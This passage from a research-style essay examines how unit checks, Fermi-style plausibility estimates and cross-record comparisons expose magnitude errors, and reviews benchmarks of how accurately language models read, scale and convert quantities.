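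To multiply two quantities, the program multiplies their values and factors and adds their exponents. To divide, it divides the values and factors and subtracts the exponents. It can add or compare two quantities only if their exponents match, and otherwise it reports an error. If the exponents match but the factors differ, as with metres and feet, a program can either convert one of the quantities itself or require the author to convert it. Allen (2026), in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, prefers to require the author to convert. Excel does not check units, so it adds 5 feet to 5 metres and gets 10, as Antoniu, Steckler and colleagues (2004) point out in *Validating the Unit Correctness of Spreadsheet Programs*.

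Some conversions need more than a scale factor. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also requires adding 32, which Chambers and Erwig's checker can't do. They accepted this limitation because only 2 of the 487 spreadsheets they had collected needed such a conversion.

### One infusion, right and wrong

Suppose a 70-kilogram patient needs 5 micrograms of a drug per kilogram of body weight per minute (5 µg/kg/min). The drug comes in a 250-millilitre bag containing 400 milligrams. The patient needs 5 × 70 × 60 = 21,000 micrograms an hour, or 21 milligrams. Each millilitre contains 400 / 250 = 1.6 milligrams, so the pump should deliver 21 / 1.6 = 13.1 millilitres an hour.

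The table shows how a program would store this calculation, with the gram, the litre and the hour as reference units. (Volume is strictly length cubed, but a separate column makes the table easier to read.)

| Quantity | Value | Scale factor | Mass exponent | Volume exponent | Time exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, 5 µg/kg/min | 5 | 0.00000006 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Body weight, 70 kg | 70 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
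| Dose × weight | 350 | 0.00006 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Concentration, 1.6 mg/mL | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Pump rate (dose × weight ÷ concentration) | 218.75 | 0.00006 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The last value times its factor is 0.013125 litres an hour, which is again 13.1 millilitres.

If someone forgets to multiply by the patient's weight, the result has a mass exponent of −1. A pump rate is volume divided by time, with no mass in it, so the program reports an error.

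If someone instead forgets to convert micrograms to milligrams, they divide 21,000 by 1.6 and get 13,125 millilitres an hour. Comparing exponents doesn't catch this mistake, because micrograms and milligrams are both units of mass, but comparing scale factors does. The program calculates that 21,000 micrograms an hour at 1.6 milligrams per millilitre is 13.1 millilitres an hour, so the written answer is 1,000 times too high. According to Allen, a units checker found a similar error in a widely used weather model, where an equation converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by a millionth instead of a million.

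Now suppose the source itself gives the dose as 5 *milligrams* per kilogram per minute. A research assistant that makes no mistakes calculates 5 × 70 × 60 = 21,000 milligrams an hour, divides by 1.6 and again gets 13,125 millilitres an hour. This time the check passes because every exponent and factor agrees, although the patient would receive a thousand times the intended dose. The pump would empty the bag in 69 seconds, which a nurse would find absurd, but the program has no information about how long a bag should last.

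### Why the wrong dose passes

A unit check takes the inputs as given and tests only what the author did with them. A calculation would pass even if the source gave a patient's weight as 700 kilograms, or labeled a weight in pounds as kilograms. The check can expose an error only when at least two statements about units conflict.

Allen proves a theorem that helps explain this limit. If a program's units are consistent and it contains no conversions, changing the size of a unit changes the output only by the factor that the output's own unit requires. In other words, "no program can depend on how big a meter is." With conversions, the theorem still holds as long as all units of one dimension change by the same factor. The pump rate's unit doesn't include mass, so the rate would stay the same if every mass in the problem were a thousand times larger. Consistent units therefore can't show whether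 the amounts of drug are large or small.

Hao's endnote on Cerrillos, with both figures in litres, would have passed for the same reason. The black plastic paper would also have passed a check of units alone, because nanograms per kilogram per day times kilograms gives nanograms per day whether the product is 42,000 or 420,000. But a program that stores the values can also redo the multiplication. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) describes a verifier that recomputes each step of a language model's calculation, compares the values, and uses Pint, a software library for physical quantities, to compare the units. The paper warns that this doesn't guarantee scientific correctness, because the verifier leaves the meaning of each step to the model.

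### Sources that contradict themselves

A unit check can find an inherited error if the source contains enough information to contradict it. Antoniu and colleagues ran their spreadsheet checker, XeLda, on 22 worksheets that accompanied a published book on spreadsheets in science and engineering. They expected no errors and only wanted to measure the program's speed, but XeLda found errors in three worksheets. In two of these, a label had the wrong unit, which conflicted with the unit XeLda derived from the formulas.

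The program could detect the infusion error in the same way if the source also gave the pump rate as 13.1 millilitres an hour. It would calculate a rate of 13,125 from the dose and report a conflict, though it couldn't determine whether the dose or the stated rate was wrong.

Even a table of conversion factors can be checked for internal consistency. In an example from Allen, a programmer declares that a yard is 3 feet, that a foot is 0.3048 metres and, by a typing error, that a yard is 0.9 metres. Converting a yard to feet and then to metres gives 0.9144 metres, so the three declarations can't all be true. If the programmer had left out the first one, the other two would be consistent and the check would miss the error.

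### From programming languages to spreadsheets

The standard example of a unit error in software is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999. Ground software reported the thrusters' impulse in pound-seconds, but the specification called for newton-seconds. In their account of the loss, Chambers and Erwig give a pound as 4.48 newtons. The correct figure is 4.45, but a unit check would accept either, because both are in newtons per pound.

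Researchers have worked on unit checks for programming languages since at least the 1970s. Microsoft's language F# has built-in unit checks and rejects a program with inconsistent units before it runs. Pint, a Python library, can check units only while a program is running (Nakov et al., 2022). The manuscript-checking system Skepthical uses Pint.

Most scientific programmers still don't use such tools, according to *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* (2020). One reason is that someone has to label the variables with units, and a program of 10,000 lines can have about 1,000 variables. Software can infer many of the labels. For instance, it can work out the unit of distance divided by time from the units of distance and time. In a set of small Fortran programs, this reduced the labelling by about 80%.

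Spreadsheets have the same problem. XeLda's users had to enter a unit for each number themselves. Abraham and Erwig's *How to Communicate Unit Error Messages in Spreadsheets?* describes UCheck, which instead uses the row and column headers as units. It can therefore flag adding apples to oranges, but it can't check metres against seconds.

Chambers and Erwig's program combines header reading with a check of physical units. In 40 spreadsheets, it raised 21 flags, of which 18 were real errors (86% precision). The researchers also inspected the sheets by hand and found no errors it had missed. However, the program had failed to match the headers to the right cells in 10 sheets, and the researchers corrected this before running the unit check. It would probably have done worse without these corrections. All three false alarms came from misread labels. For example, a sheet that adds hourly passes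 to day passes can appear to add hours to days.

The flags were in 17 of the 40 sheets, or 42.5%. Williams, Negreanu and colleagues (2020) cite this in *Understanding and Inferring Units in Spreadsheets* as the share of spreadsheets with dimension errors, and use it to decide how accurate their own program needs to be. But Chambers and Erwig drew their 40 sheets from the 487 that had dimensions, out of 1,977 with formulas. Scaled to all the sheets with formulas, the share is roughly 10%, which still includes the false alarms. A research assistant that read only the later paper would pass on a figure about four times too high for spreadsheets in general.

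Williams and colleagues also counted the cells that still needed labelling after software had inferred what it could from formulas and number formats. The average was 87 per workbook in a collection from the energy company Enron and 19 in another. Their program could recognise the unit in a header such as "Apples (kg)", but not in "Credit Card Charges", which contains no unit even though any reader knows that it refers to money. When they added a method that guesses the dimension from the meaning of the words, recall rose by 30% and precision fell somewhat.

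### Labels from a language model

A language model can easily read "Credit Card Charges", so it is a natural choice for writing the labels. Trail of Bits' *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* (2026) describes a tool that does this for financial software. The model lists a program's units, writes them beside variables and formulas, extends the labels to the rest of the code, and looks for places where they disagree. Each label can include the number of decimal places as well as the unit, much as a table header might read "litres, in thousands". In one project, Trail of Bits had found a function that expected an amount of assets but received a number of decimal places. Such labels would expose this kind of mismatch.

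Trail of Bits tested its own tool on errors from several of its unpublished audits, with ten samples for each codebase. The tool found 93% of the errors (standard deviation 12%), and a plain prompt found 50% (standard deviation 20%). The announcement doesn't give the number of codebases or errors in the test. It also doesn't give the tool's precision, so users can't know how many false alarms to expect. The difference is large enough that labelling first probably helps, but other users may not get 93%. The firm doesn't expect the tool to find every error.

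In the tool's current instructions, Trail of Bits' *Dimensional Analysis*, a language model agent also does the final comparison. The result is therefore less dependable than a compiler's, although Trail of Bits writes that the tool flags mismatches "mechanically". The instructions tell the model to make its best guess when a dimension is uncertain and to report the uncertainty. Before reporting a mismatch, the tool tries to "repair" labels that it may have guessed badly. This should reduce false alarms, but it could hide a real error if the model changes a correct label to fit a faulty formula.

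### A perfect score on templated problems

*BioDimBench* (2026) tests unit checks on biomedical calculations such as doses and dilutions. It has 500 word problems built from templates and 3,000 candidate solutions. The wrong solutions contain five kinds of error: wrong arithmetic, a wrong formula, a wrong conversion, a wrong unit, and a wrong unit beside a plausible number. A checker that compared only each solution's number with the correct answer had a recall of 0.60. When it also compared the unit, recall rose to 1.00. The scores imply that neither version raised any false alarms.

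Most of this probably follows from the design. Each problem has six candidates, which fits one correct solution and one for each of five kinds of error. Comparing only the numbers would then find the three kinds that change the number and miss the two that change only the unit, for a score of exactly 0.60. If only one kind in ten had changed only the unit, the same checker would have scored 0.90. The perfect score is no more surprising, because every error changes the number or the unit, and the checker has the right answer for both.

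*BioDimBench* shows why someone grading a model's answers should check the units. *CoSineVerifier* (2025), a system for grading scientific answers, tells its model to accept an answer with the right number and no unit. But *BioDimBench* can't show how well a unit check finds inherited errors, because a research assistant has no answer key for its sources.

Pure unit errors may also be a small share of models' calculation errors. *CMPhysBench* (2025) sorted roughly 300 to 460 errors from each of 17 models on physics problems. No model had more than six unit or dimension errors, less than 2% of its total. Misused concepts and faulty mathematics were far more common. A unit check might still catch more than 2% of errors, because a wrong formula often has the wrong dimensions.

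### Finding the quantities in prose

In a spreadsheet or a program, the formulas show which numbers belong together. In an article, a checker first has to find the numbers, attach each one to its unit and subject, and work out how they are related. The arithmetic after that is exact, but it can't correct a misreading. Even a single word can be ambiguous, as in Chambers and Erwig's example of "charge", which could refer to money or electricity.

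*Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (Zhang, 2026) compared several checkers on 1,500 pairs, each with a sentence from a scientific paper and a summary that might contain an error. One checker extracted quantities with a dedicated program, quantulum, and compared their units with Pint. For summaries that gave a quantity the wrong dimension, it scored 0.548 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. A more elaborate rule-based checker scored 0.620. Language models that read the sentences directly did much better, with 0.975 for GPT-5.5 and 1.000 for Claude Opus 4.7.

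The elaborate checker also accepted only 48% of correct summaries that restated a quantity in an equivalent form, such as 95 °C as 368.15 K. Pint converts between these units correctly, so the checker probably failed to find the quantities or match them up. Ordinary prose is probably harder, because Zhang used only sentences in which quantulum could find at least one quantity, and none with more than three. The perfect score for Opus 4.7 may slightly overstate its accuracy, since the same model had decided the correct label for the 140 pairs on which two other models disagreed. All of these checkers compared a summary with its source, so none could find an error inherited from the source.

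A language model that extracts quantities well can still supply a unit that the source doesn't give. Given the water utility's table for Cerrillos, which had no units, a model could leave the unit blank, take "liters" from the request above the table, or infer cubic metres from the size of the town. A blank would at least stop the calculation and alert the reader that nobody had stated the unit. If the model fills in litres, the program receives a complete quantity, and the units in the rest of the calculation will be consistent with it.

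## When does a plausibility check expose a wrong magnitude?

A plausibility check compares a reported figure with an estimate or other data. It exposes a wrong magnitude if the error is clearly larger than the uncertainty in the comparison. For example, dividing the Cerrillos water figure by the number of residents exposes an error that a unit check would miss.

### A city's electricity

Suppose a source reports that a city of one million people uses 15 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a day. Few readers know whether that is a lot. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit on household bills, so each resident would use 15,000 kWh a day. To use that much, every resident would have to run more than 300 electric kettles, at about 2 kilowatts each, day and night.

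The kettle comparison shows that the figure is wrong but gives little idea of the right one. A checker can approximate the right figure with a Fermi estimate, which multiplies a few roughly known quantities. If homes average 2.5 people, the city has 400,000 homes. If each home uses 10 kWh a day, all the homes together use 4 million kWh. Shops, offices and factories might use twice as much as the homes, so the total is about 12 million kWh, or 12 gigawatt-hours (GWh). The reported figure is 1,250 times this estimate.

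A logarithmic scale is best for comparing the reported and estimated figures, because errors in the factors multiply. The gap is log₁₀(reported ÷ estimated), here log₁₀(1,250), or 3.1. Figures ten times too high and ten times too low have gaps of equal size, 1 and −1.

A gap of about 3 orders of magnitude suggests the author wrote terawatt-hours instead of gigawatt-hours. With 15 GWh a day, the gap falls to 0.1. But the author may have written "a day" instead of "a year". Fifteen terawatt-hours a year is 41 GWh a day, about 3.4 times the estimate, and the estimate is too rough to rule that out. The check shows the figure needs correcting, but an assistant would have to go back to the original data to choose between the two corrections.

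### Choosing a threshold

How large a gap should count as suspicious depends on how good the estimate is. Suppose it has four factors, and the error in each has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log₁₀ scale. Each factor is then within about 1.6 times the true value two-thirds of the time. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent errors add up, so the standard deviation of the whole estimate is

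σ = √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4

This corresponds to a factor of 2.5. If all four factors were 1.6 times too high, the estimate would be more than six times too high, but independent errors usually cancel in part.

Suppose the checker flags every figure whose gap exceeds a threshold t in either direction. If the figure is correct, the gap is only the estimate's own error, and the chance of a false alarm is 2 × (1 − Φ(t/σ)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the figure is 10ᵏ times too high, the gap is centred on k instead of zero, and the chance of catching the error is very nearly 1 − Φ((t − k)/σ). For a tenfold error (k = 1), with t = 0.8 and σ = 0.4, this chance is 1 − Φ(−0.5), or about 69%.

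| | Flag gaps above 0.8 (a factor of 6.3) | Flag gaps above 1.5 (a factor of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct figures flagged | 4.6% | 0.02% |
| Tenfold errors caught | 69% | 11% |
| Hundredfold errors caught | 99.9% | 89% |
| Thousandfold errors caught | nearly all | 99.99% |

In a document with 200 figures, two of them ten times too high, the lower threshold would find 1.4 errors on average and raise 9 false alarms. Only 13% of its flags would mark real errors. If the two figures were a thousand times too high, the higher threshold would almost always find both and would raise about one false alarm per 30 documents. An assistant that checks every figure it reads should therefore probably use the higher threshold. It would miss most tenfold errors, but it can find some of them by redoing the arithmetic if the source gives the factors.

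The table assumes that errors on the logarithmic scale are normally distributed with a mean of zero and independent across factors. If the estimates are typically twice the true value, the lower threshold flags 11% of correct figures. It also catches 89% of figures that are ten times too low but only 40% of those that are ten times too high. If the estimates are unbiased but the errors in all four factors are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the lower threshold flags 32% of correct figures.

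The value of 0.2 per factor is also an assumption. In *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities* (Kreis, Groß and Pachur, 2024), 286 German speakers each estimated the populations of 32 countries. Participants' median error averaged 0.36 orders of magnitude, a factor of 2.3. If errors are normally distributed, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.53. A threshold of 0.8 would then flag 13% of correct figures and catch 65% of tenfold errors. Raising the threshold to 1.07 would bring false alarms back to 4.6%, but the check would catch only 45% of tenfold errors. It would still catch nearly all thousandfold errors.

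Participants' median errors ranged from 0.02 to 1.12. At a threshold of 0.8, the least accurate participant would have flagged more than half of all correct population figures.

### Reference numbers and comparisons

People can learn to estimate better. *Understanding and Improving Real-world Quantitative Estimation* (Brown and Siegler, 1991) describes "seeding" people's knowledge with numerical facts. In a later experiment, participants learned the populations of 24 countries and then estimated those of 75 others more accurately. Four months later they had forgotten the populations they had learned, but the benefit was as large as it had been right after learning. They seem to have kept a sense of how populous countries usually are.

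A reporter who has looked up the water use of two dozen towns might likewise remember roughly how much a town uses. But the benefit in the experiment was specific to the topic, so knowing populations would hardly help anyone judge a dose in nanograms.

A more general skill, placing numbers accurately on a line, may also matter. Kreis and colleagues asked participants to place numbers on a line from 0 to 1,000, much like the task in which many adults put a million near the middle of a line that ends at a billion. Participants who placed numbers more accurately also estimated populations more accurately. The relationship was modest. Participants who were one standard deviation more accurate on the line were, on average, 0.09 of a standard deviation more accurate in their estimates. The relationship held in a second experiment with 592 people, even after the researchers controlled for how often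 participants had engaged with the subject of country populations. Neither experiment tested whether practising on number lines improves people's estimates.

An author can also make the comparison for the reader, with a sentence such as "695,000 square kilometers is about the size of Texas" (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018, *To Put That in Perspective*). Researchers call such a sentence a "perspective". Three randomised online experiments with more than 3,200 participants tested perspectives (Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman, 2016, *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*). The perspectives helped people remember figures they had read, estimate figures they had not read, and detect errors in figures the researchers had altered. Perspectives on the areas and populations of countries improved comprehension for up to six weeks, according to a later review of this work (Cao, Spatharioti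 and colleagues, 2023, *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*).

Cao and colleagues also compared three ways of producing perspectives for dollar amounts in the news. The first divides the amount by the US population, so that $330 billion becomes about $1,000 per person. The second uses comparisons proposed by online workers, and the third searches thousands of quantities from Wikipedia for one that suits the article. Participants acted as editors trying to make articles more readable. On average, dividing by population did about as well as the Wikipedia method, and both did better than the workers' suggestions. A combination of all three did best.

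The editors were choosing helpful sentences, but a comparison that reads well may still fail to expose a wrong magnitude. In one of the study's examples, a $100 million cut to the US military budget is about $0.30 per person. If the true cut were $1 billion, it would be $3 per person, and few readers could tell which is more plausible. The Wikipedia method describes the same cut as about 0.01% of the military budget, which gives readers a better chance of noticing an error.

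### Models' estimates

Language models were very poor at Fermi estimates a few years ago. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, collected 928 questions from quizzes, science olympiads and websites, such as how many jelly beans fill a bucket. They scored each answer with the formula

score = max(0, 1 − ⅓ × |log₁₀(answer ÷ reference answer)|)

An answer loses a third of a point for each order of magnitude it is off, and scores nothing if it is off by three or more. A T5 language model trained on such questions scored at most 0.21 when it had to answer from the question alone, slightly below the 0.22 for answering "1,000" to every question.

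A model could also reach a good estimate through nonsensical reasoning. When asked how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment, T5 estimated 100,000, close to the reference answer of 85,090, but it got there by multiplying 10,000 people in the air by "10 stations in Europe". A checker that looked only at the final estimate would have counted it as support for a correct figure.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested 15 newer models on 529 of these questions with extended reasoning turned off. The models were small by current standards, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the model, a single answer was within half an order of magnitude of the reference on 12% to 34% of the questions and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%. If these models had checked the reference answers against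 their own estimates, they would have flagged that same 30% to 63%, even at the very lenient threshold of 2.

A research assistant would usually face easier questions. The answers in this set range from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, and many questions concern strange quantities that nobody would look up. With one of the study's two sets of prompts, the models also had to give a number before explaining it, so they could not work towards the answer in writing. With the other set, the range was still only 14% to 34%.

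Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging a model's repeated answers to a question barely reduced the error, because most of the error was common to all the answers. They collected about 350 answers per model to each question and split each error into a part common to all of the model's answers to that question and a part that varied between answers. For the median model, the common part accounted for 90.6% of the variance. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging would have removed 74% to 79% of the error.

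Letting copies of a model discuss the question didn't help much either. After three rounds, the spread of their answers had shrunk by 93%, but the common error was practically unchanged. An assistant that treats agreement among its own repeated estimates as evidence of accuracy will be too confident. (The experiment also had some magnitude errors of its own. The program that passed answers between copies misread some numbers written with powers of ten, so in 22.5% of these teams a model saw a figure that its teammate had not written. Leaving out those teams did not change the result.)

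Different models also tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. By the more robust measures, their errors correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of one of them, but no mixture was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Students inspecting spreadsheets in groups had a similar problem, though they gained far more from working together.

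All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically near two million. Based on the slopes that Fortuna and Bertalanič report, the models would underestimate a quantity of about two billion by a factor of roughly 4 to 28. A checker with this bias would tend to flag correct large figures as too high, and it might accept a large figure that is missing a zero. The bias explains only a small part of the errors, so correcting for it would leave most of them.

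Splitting an estimate into factors, as in the electricity example, can make a model's answer worse. In one test, the models listed the factors and a program multiplied them, which ruled out arithmetic mistakes. The teams' average error rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The models had evidently chosen bad factors, and multiplying several bad factors can give a result further from the truth than one bad guess. Also giving the models a fixed list of reference values increased the error further.

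That looks like the opposite of what happened when people learned reference populations, but those people learned facts about the subject they were asked about, while the models got the same list for every question. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test models that look up a value for each factor, as a research assistant can. In the electricity example, an assistant could search for the number of homes and their average consumption instead of guessing both.

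### Models' confidence in their estimates

A checker could allow for poor estimates if the model could judge its own uncertainty accurately. It would ask the model for a range that is 99% likely to contain the true value and flag any figure outside it. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small, cheap models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for such ranges on science olympiad questions. On average, the 99% ranges contained the true answer only about 65% of the time. At that rate, the checker would flag about a third of correct figures instead of the intended 1%.

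Asking GPT-4o-mini for more certainty made little difference to how often its ranges contained the answer. They did so 63% of the time when the target was 90%, 59% when it was 95% and 64% when it was 99%.

Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges with conformal prediction. This method uses questions with known answers to measure how far each true answer lies outside the model's range. It then sorts these distances and widens every new range by one of the largest. With 500 questions and a target of 99%, that would be the fifth largest. After this adjustment, the ranges contained the answer about as often as they should. The method guarantees this only if the new questions resemble the old ones, and a range calibrated on olympiad questions may not suit questions about municipal water use. More wrong figures also fall inside wider ranges, so the check misses them.

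In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) used questions closer to a research assistant's work. They computed 178 statistics from data on salaries, company finance and health, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. They combined the conditions at random, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answer in training. Six models gave each estimate as a probability distribution, but the researchers set aside the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, after it failed to interpret units correctly.

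Most of the models' estimates were about as accurate as an average of five records drawn at random from the data. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than a five-record estimate for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance ones and 37% of the salary ones. A model's confidence was only weakly related to its accuracy.

Even five records may be enough to expose a wrong magnitude. The average weight of five adults is rarely more than a quarter away from the population average, so it would easily show that a reported average of 800 kilograms is wrong. Errors in company funding are harder to catch, because one huge company can dominate an average, and even a sensible estimate might be off by a factor of ten.

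None of these studies included the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Those models probably estimate better, especially if they can reason at length or look up the factors. It is less clear whether they are also better at identifying their own poor estimates, since a model's estimates can improve without its ability to judge them improving.

### Unit errors in chemical data

A checker may not need an estimate when other records exist. Chemists often measure how strongly a compound acts on a protein by its IC50, the concentration that halves the protein's activity. Databases collect these values from many papers, and chemists usually compare them on a log₁₀ scale. A micromole is 1,000 nanomoles, so confusing the two moves a value by exactly 3 log units.

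Laboratories testing the same compound seldom get the same result. *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources* lists differences in acidity, temperature and duration among the reasons. *Comparability of Mixed IC50 Data* puts the standard deviation for IC50 at 0.68 log units, a factor of almost five. *Probabilistic Random Forest improves bioactivity predictions close to the classification threshold* cites a 2012 estimate by Kramer and colleagues of 0.54 log units for Ki, a related measure of how tightly a compound binds.

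Two records of the same compound and protein that differ by exactly 3.00 are therefore suspicious. If 0.68 is the standard deviation of a single measurement, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of 0.68 × √2, or 0.96. If the errors are normally distributed, only about one pair in 16,000 would differ by 3.00 to two decimal places.

Two independent measurements would rarely differ by exactly 3.00, even if one had the wrong unit, because results usually vary between laboratories. A difference of exactly 3.00 therefore suggests that both records come from the same measurement and that someone copied it once with the wrong unit. This makes the check well suited to inherited errors, but it doesn't show which record is wrong, and it finds nothing if the database has only the wrong one.

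A chemist can also look at all the pairs in a database together. If the differences arose only from laboratory variation, about as many pairs should differ by 3.00 as by 2.99 or 3.01. A spike at 3.00 points to unit errors, and this comparison doesn't assume that laboratory variation is normally distributed.

### Growth records and company filings

Children's growth records allow a finer check because each weight can be compared with the child's others. Suppose a toddler's weight is recorded as 12 kilograms in January, 26.5 in February and 12.4 in March. Someone probably entered pounds in February, since 12 kilograms is 26.5 pounds. A Fermi estimate with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.8 would catch only about 13% of such errors, which are off by a factor of 2.2, but the January and March weights make this one obvious.

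*A framework for conducting GWAS using repeated measures data* used growthcleanr, a program that compares each measurement with a weighted average of the child's other measurements. It flags pounds entered as kilograms, heights entered as weights, children who appear to shrink by more than 3 centimetres, repeated values and other oddities. The researchers removed between 4.2% and 16% of the measurements, depending on the group of children. Those percentages don't measure how common unit errors are, because they include every reason for a flag and some flagged values may have been correct.

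With several records, a program can also work out which one is probably wrong. Shi, Korsiak and Roth (2018), in *New approach for the identification of implausible values and outliers*, added errors to 5% of the measurements of 1,211 children under two. When a child appeared to shrink between two visits, either measurement could be wrong. Their method compared each one with the trend in the child's other measurements and flagged the one that fitted worse. A research assistant could do the same with a long series of annual figures, but only if the wrong unit affects a minority of the years, which was not the case in the Cerrillos table.

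Company filings in the United States often contain the same number twice, once in the text for readers and once in a form that software can read. *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019), from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, describes a company that valued its publicly held shares at $800 million in the text and $8 billion in the data. The two numbers should be identical, so a program can flag any difference.

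Other pairs of numbers can differ for good reasons. A filing gives the number of shares on its cover and again on its balance sheet, often for different dates. The SEC wrote in 2020 that it would not expect the two to differ by, for example, more than a hundredfold unless the company had changed its capital structure. A program that used this threshold would raise few false alarms but would miss a tenfold error like the one with the $8 billion.

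Such errors persist even though the comparison is simple. In July 2025, XBRL US (2025), an organisation that promotes machine-readable reporting, relayed a notice from SEC staff who had checked annual reports for 2024. One company had reported that its publicly held shares were worth $78 million in the text and $78 in the data.

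## How accurately do language models read and convert quantities?

A plausibility check works only if the assistant has read the figure correctly. An assistant that overlooks the word "million" in a filing may report a contradiction that doesn't exist, and one that fills in a missing "million" will miss a real error.

To read a quantity, an assistant has to find the number and its unit, work out what they measure and for which period, apply any scale word or table header, and convert the result if necessary. Researchers have tested each of these steps, though rarely with the newest models.

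### Finding the number and what it measures

MeasEval, a 2021 competition in extracting measurements from scientific text, scored the parts of a measurement separately. Systems had to find the number, the unit, the thing measured, the property measured and any qualifiers (*Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI*, 2026). Qualifiers include times, places and measurement methods, according to *Wiki-Quantities and Wiki-Measurements* (2025), which describes two newer datasets for the same task, so the period a figure covers is often given in a qualifier, such as "in 2019".

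*MeasHalu* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on two leading models of 2025. The table compares them with the 2021 winner, using the prompt that gave each model its better overall score. A perfect score is 1.

| Part of the measurement | 2021 winner | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Unit | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Thing measured | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
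| Property measured | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Qualifier | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

These scores probably understate how well the models read, because a system has to mark the same words as the human annotators. *Mining experimental data from Materials Science literature with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that an older extraction tool scored about 85% on its developers' own data but only 59% on MeasEval, partly because the two sets of annotators followed different rules. (OpenAI's models of the time did no better than that tool unless the prompt included examples.) A small model that Huang and colleagues trained on MeasEval's rules found quantities better than GPT-5 did. The order of the scores is still plausible, because finding a number and its unit is easier than working out what they describe.

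Chong and Colindres (2026) got a similar result in a newer test, *LitXBench*, in which models had to extract 1,426 measurements from 19 papers on alloys. Models scored up to 0.95 on F1, which combines precision and recall, when they only had to extract individual measurements. When they also had to assign every measurement to the right material, the best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview working through a coding tool, scored 0.74. One paper described two alloys with the same composition but made under different pressures, so a model that identified materials by composition would have mixed up their properties.

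Attaching a number to the wrong quantity can produce a magnitude error even if the number and unit are right. For example, an assistant that reported the consumption of the whole water system serving Cerrillos as the use of Cerrillos residents would overstate their use more than tenfold.

Models can also take a figure from the wrong period. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes a model that, while filling in a whole table of financial indicators, used the neighbouring "Beginning Balance" column for one year-on-year change and got −3.25%. The researchers also asked for indicators of the same type one at a time, which let them trace the mistake to the demands of filling in the table.

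### Scale words and table headers

In *TAT-QA* (2021), a set of questions about tables and text in financial reports, a system gives a number and separately chooses its scale, which can be "thousand", "million", "billion", "percent" or none. The original baseline system chose the correct scale on 92.2% of test questions, according to *Answering Numerical Reasoning Questions in Table-Text Hybrid Contents* (2022). Giving that paper's own, better system the correct scales raised its final score only slightly, to 84.2%, so most of its mistakes had causes other than scale.

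Those systems predate ChatGPT. A more recent test, *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), hid figures in the annual reports of large US companies and asked models to restore them from the tables. The grading program accepts "$1,230 million" for "USD 1.23 billion" but rejects answers with the wrong scale. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were accurate overall but got 10–20% of the multi-step calculations wrong. Those errors include mistakes of every kind, so the share due to scale must be smaller.

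This test is also designed to exclude inherited errors. A hidden figure has to agree with the table, so a sentence that gave "$500 thousand" where the table had $500 million would not qualify. A high score therefore shows that a model can read a consistent report, but not that it would notice when the text and table disagree.

In *FinChain* (2025), unit and precision errors affected between 1.5% and 6% of 200 financial questions across six models. This category also includes unjustified rounding.

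*Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026) describes a model that extracted a company's revenue correctly but did not apply the label "in millions" until its second attempt. The paper reports that the first answer was off by a factor of 1,000, but leaving out "in millions" would normally make a figure a million times too small. Either the model also made another mistake, or the paper describes the scale error incorrectly.

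### Converting units

In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) tested whether models give the same answer when a problem uses a different unit. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the model must give the total length in metres. Mistral Small 4 correctly multiplied 11 by 330 to get 3,630 centimetres, but then answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3.

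Mistral Small 4 solved 98.0% of 1,000 problems when they needed no conversion, but only 69.9% when they required converting between common metric units. Of its 301 errors with conversion, 265 were wrong by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. The other four systems, which included two compressed versions of the same model, scored between 97.1% and 99.9% with conversion. All were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and none was among the strongest available. Some small models therefore make few errors in these conversions, but a larger one can still fail badly.

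Mistral Small 4 may have failed partly because it showed so little working. Its answers to these problems had a median length of 11 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), compared with 168 to 205 for the Qwen models. But its accuracy also varied with the type of problem, from 98% for adding volumes to 44% for repeated lengths like the carpenter's boards.

The same experiment shows how a grading program can understate models' accuracy. The original grader didn't recognise numbers written like "1.494 × 10⁴", so it passed only 0.5% to 34.7% of answers to problems in scientific notation. After Atta-Duncan converted the notation, between 88.6% and 99.6% were correct.

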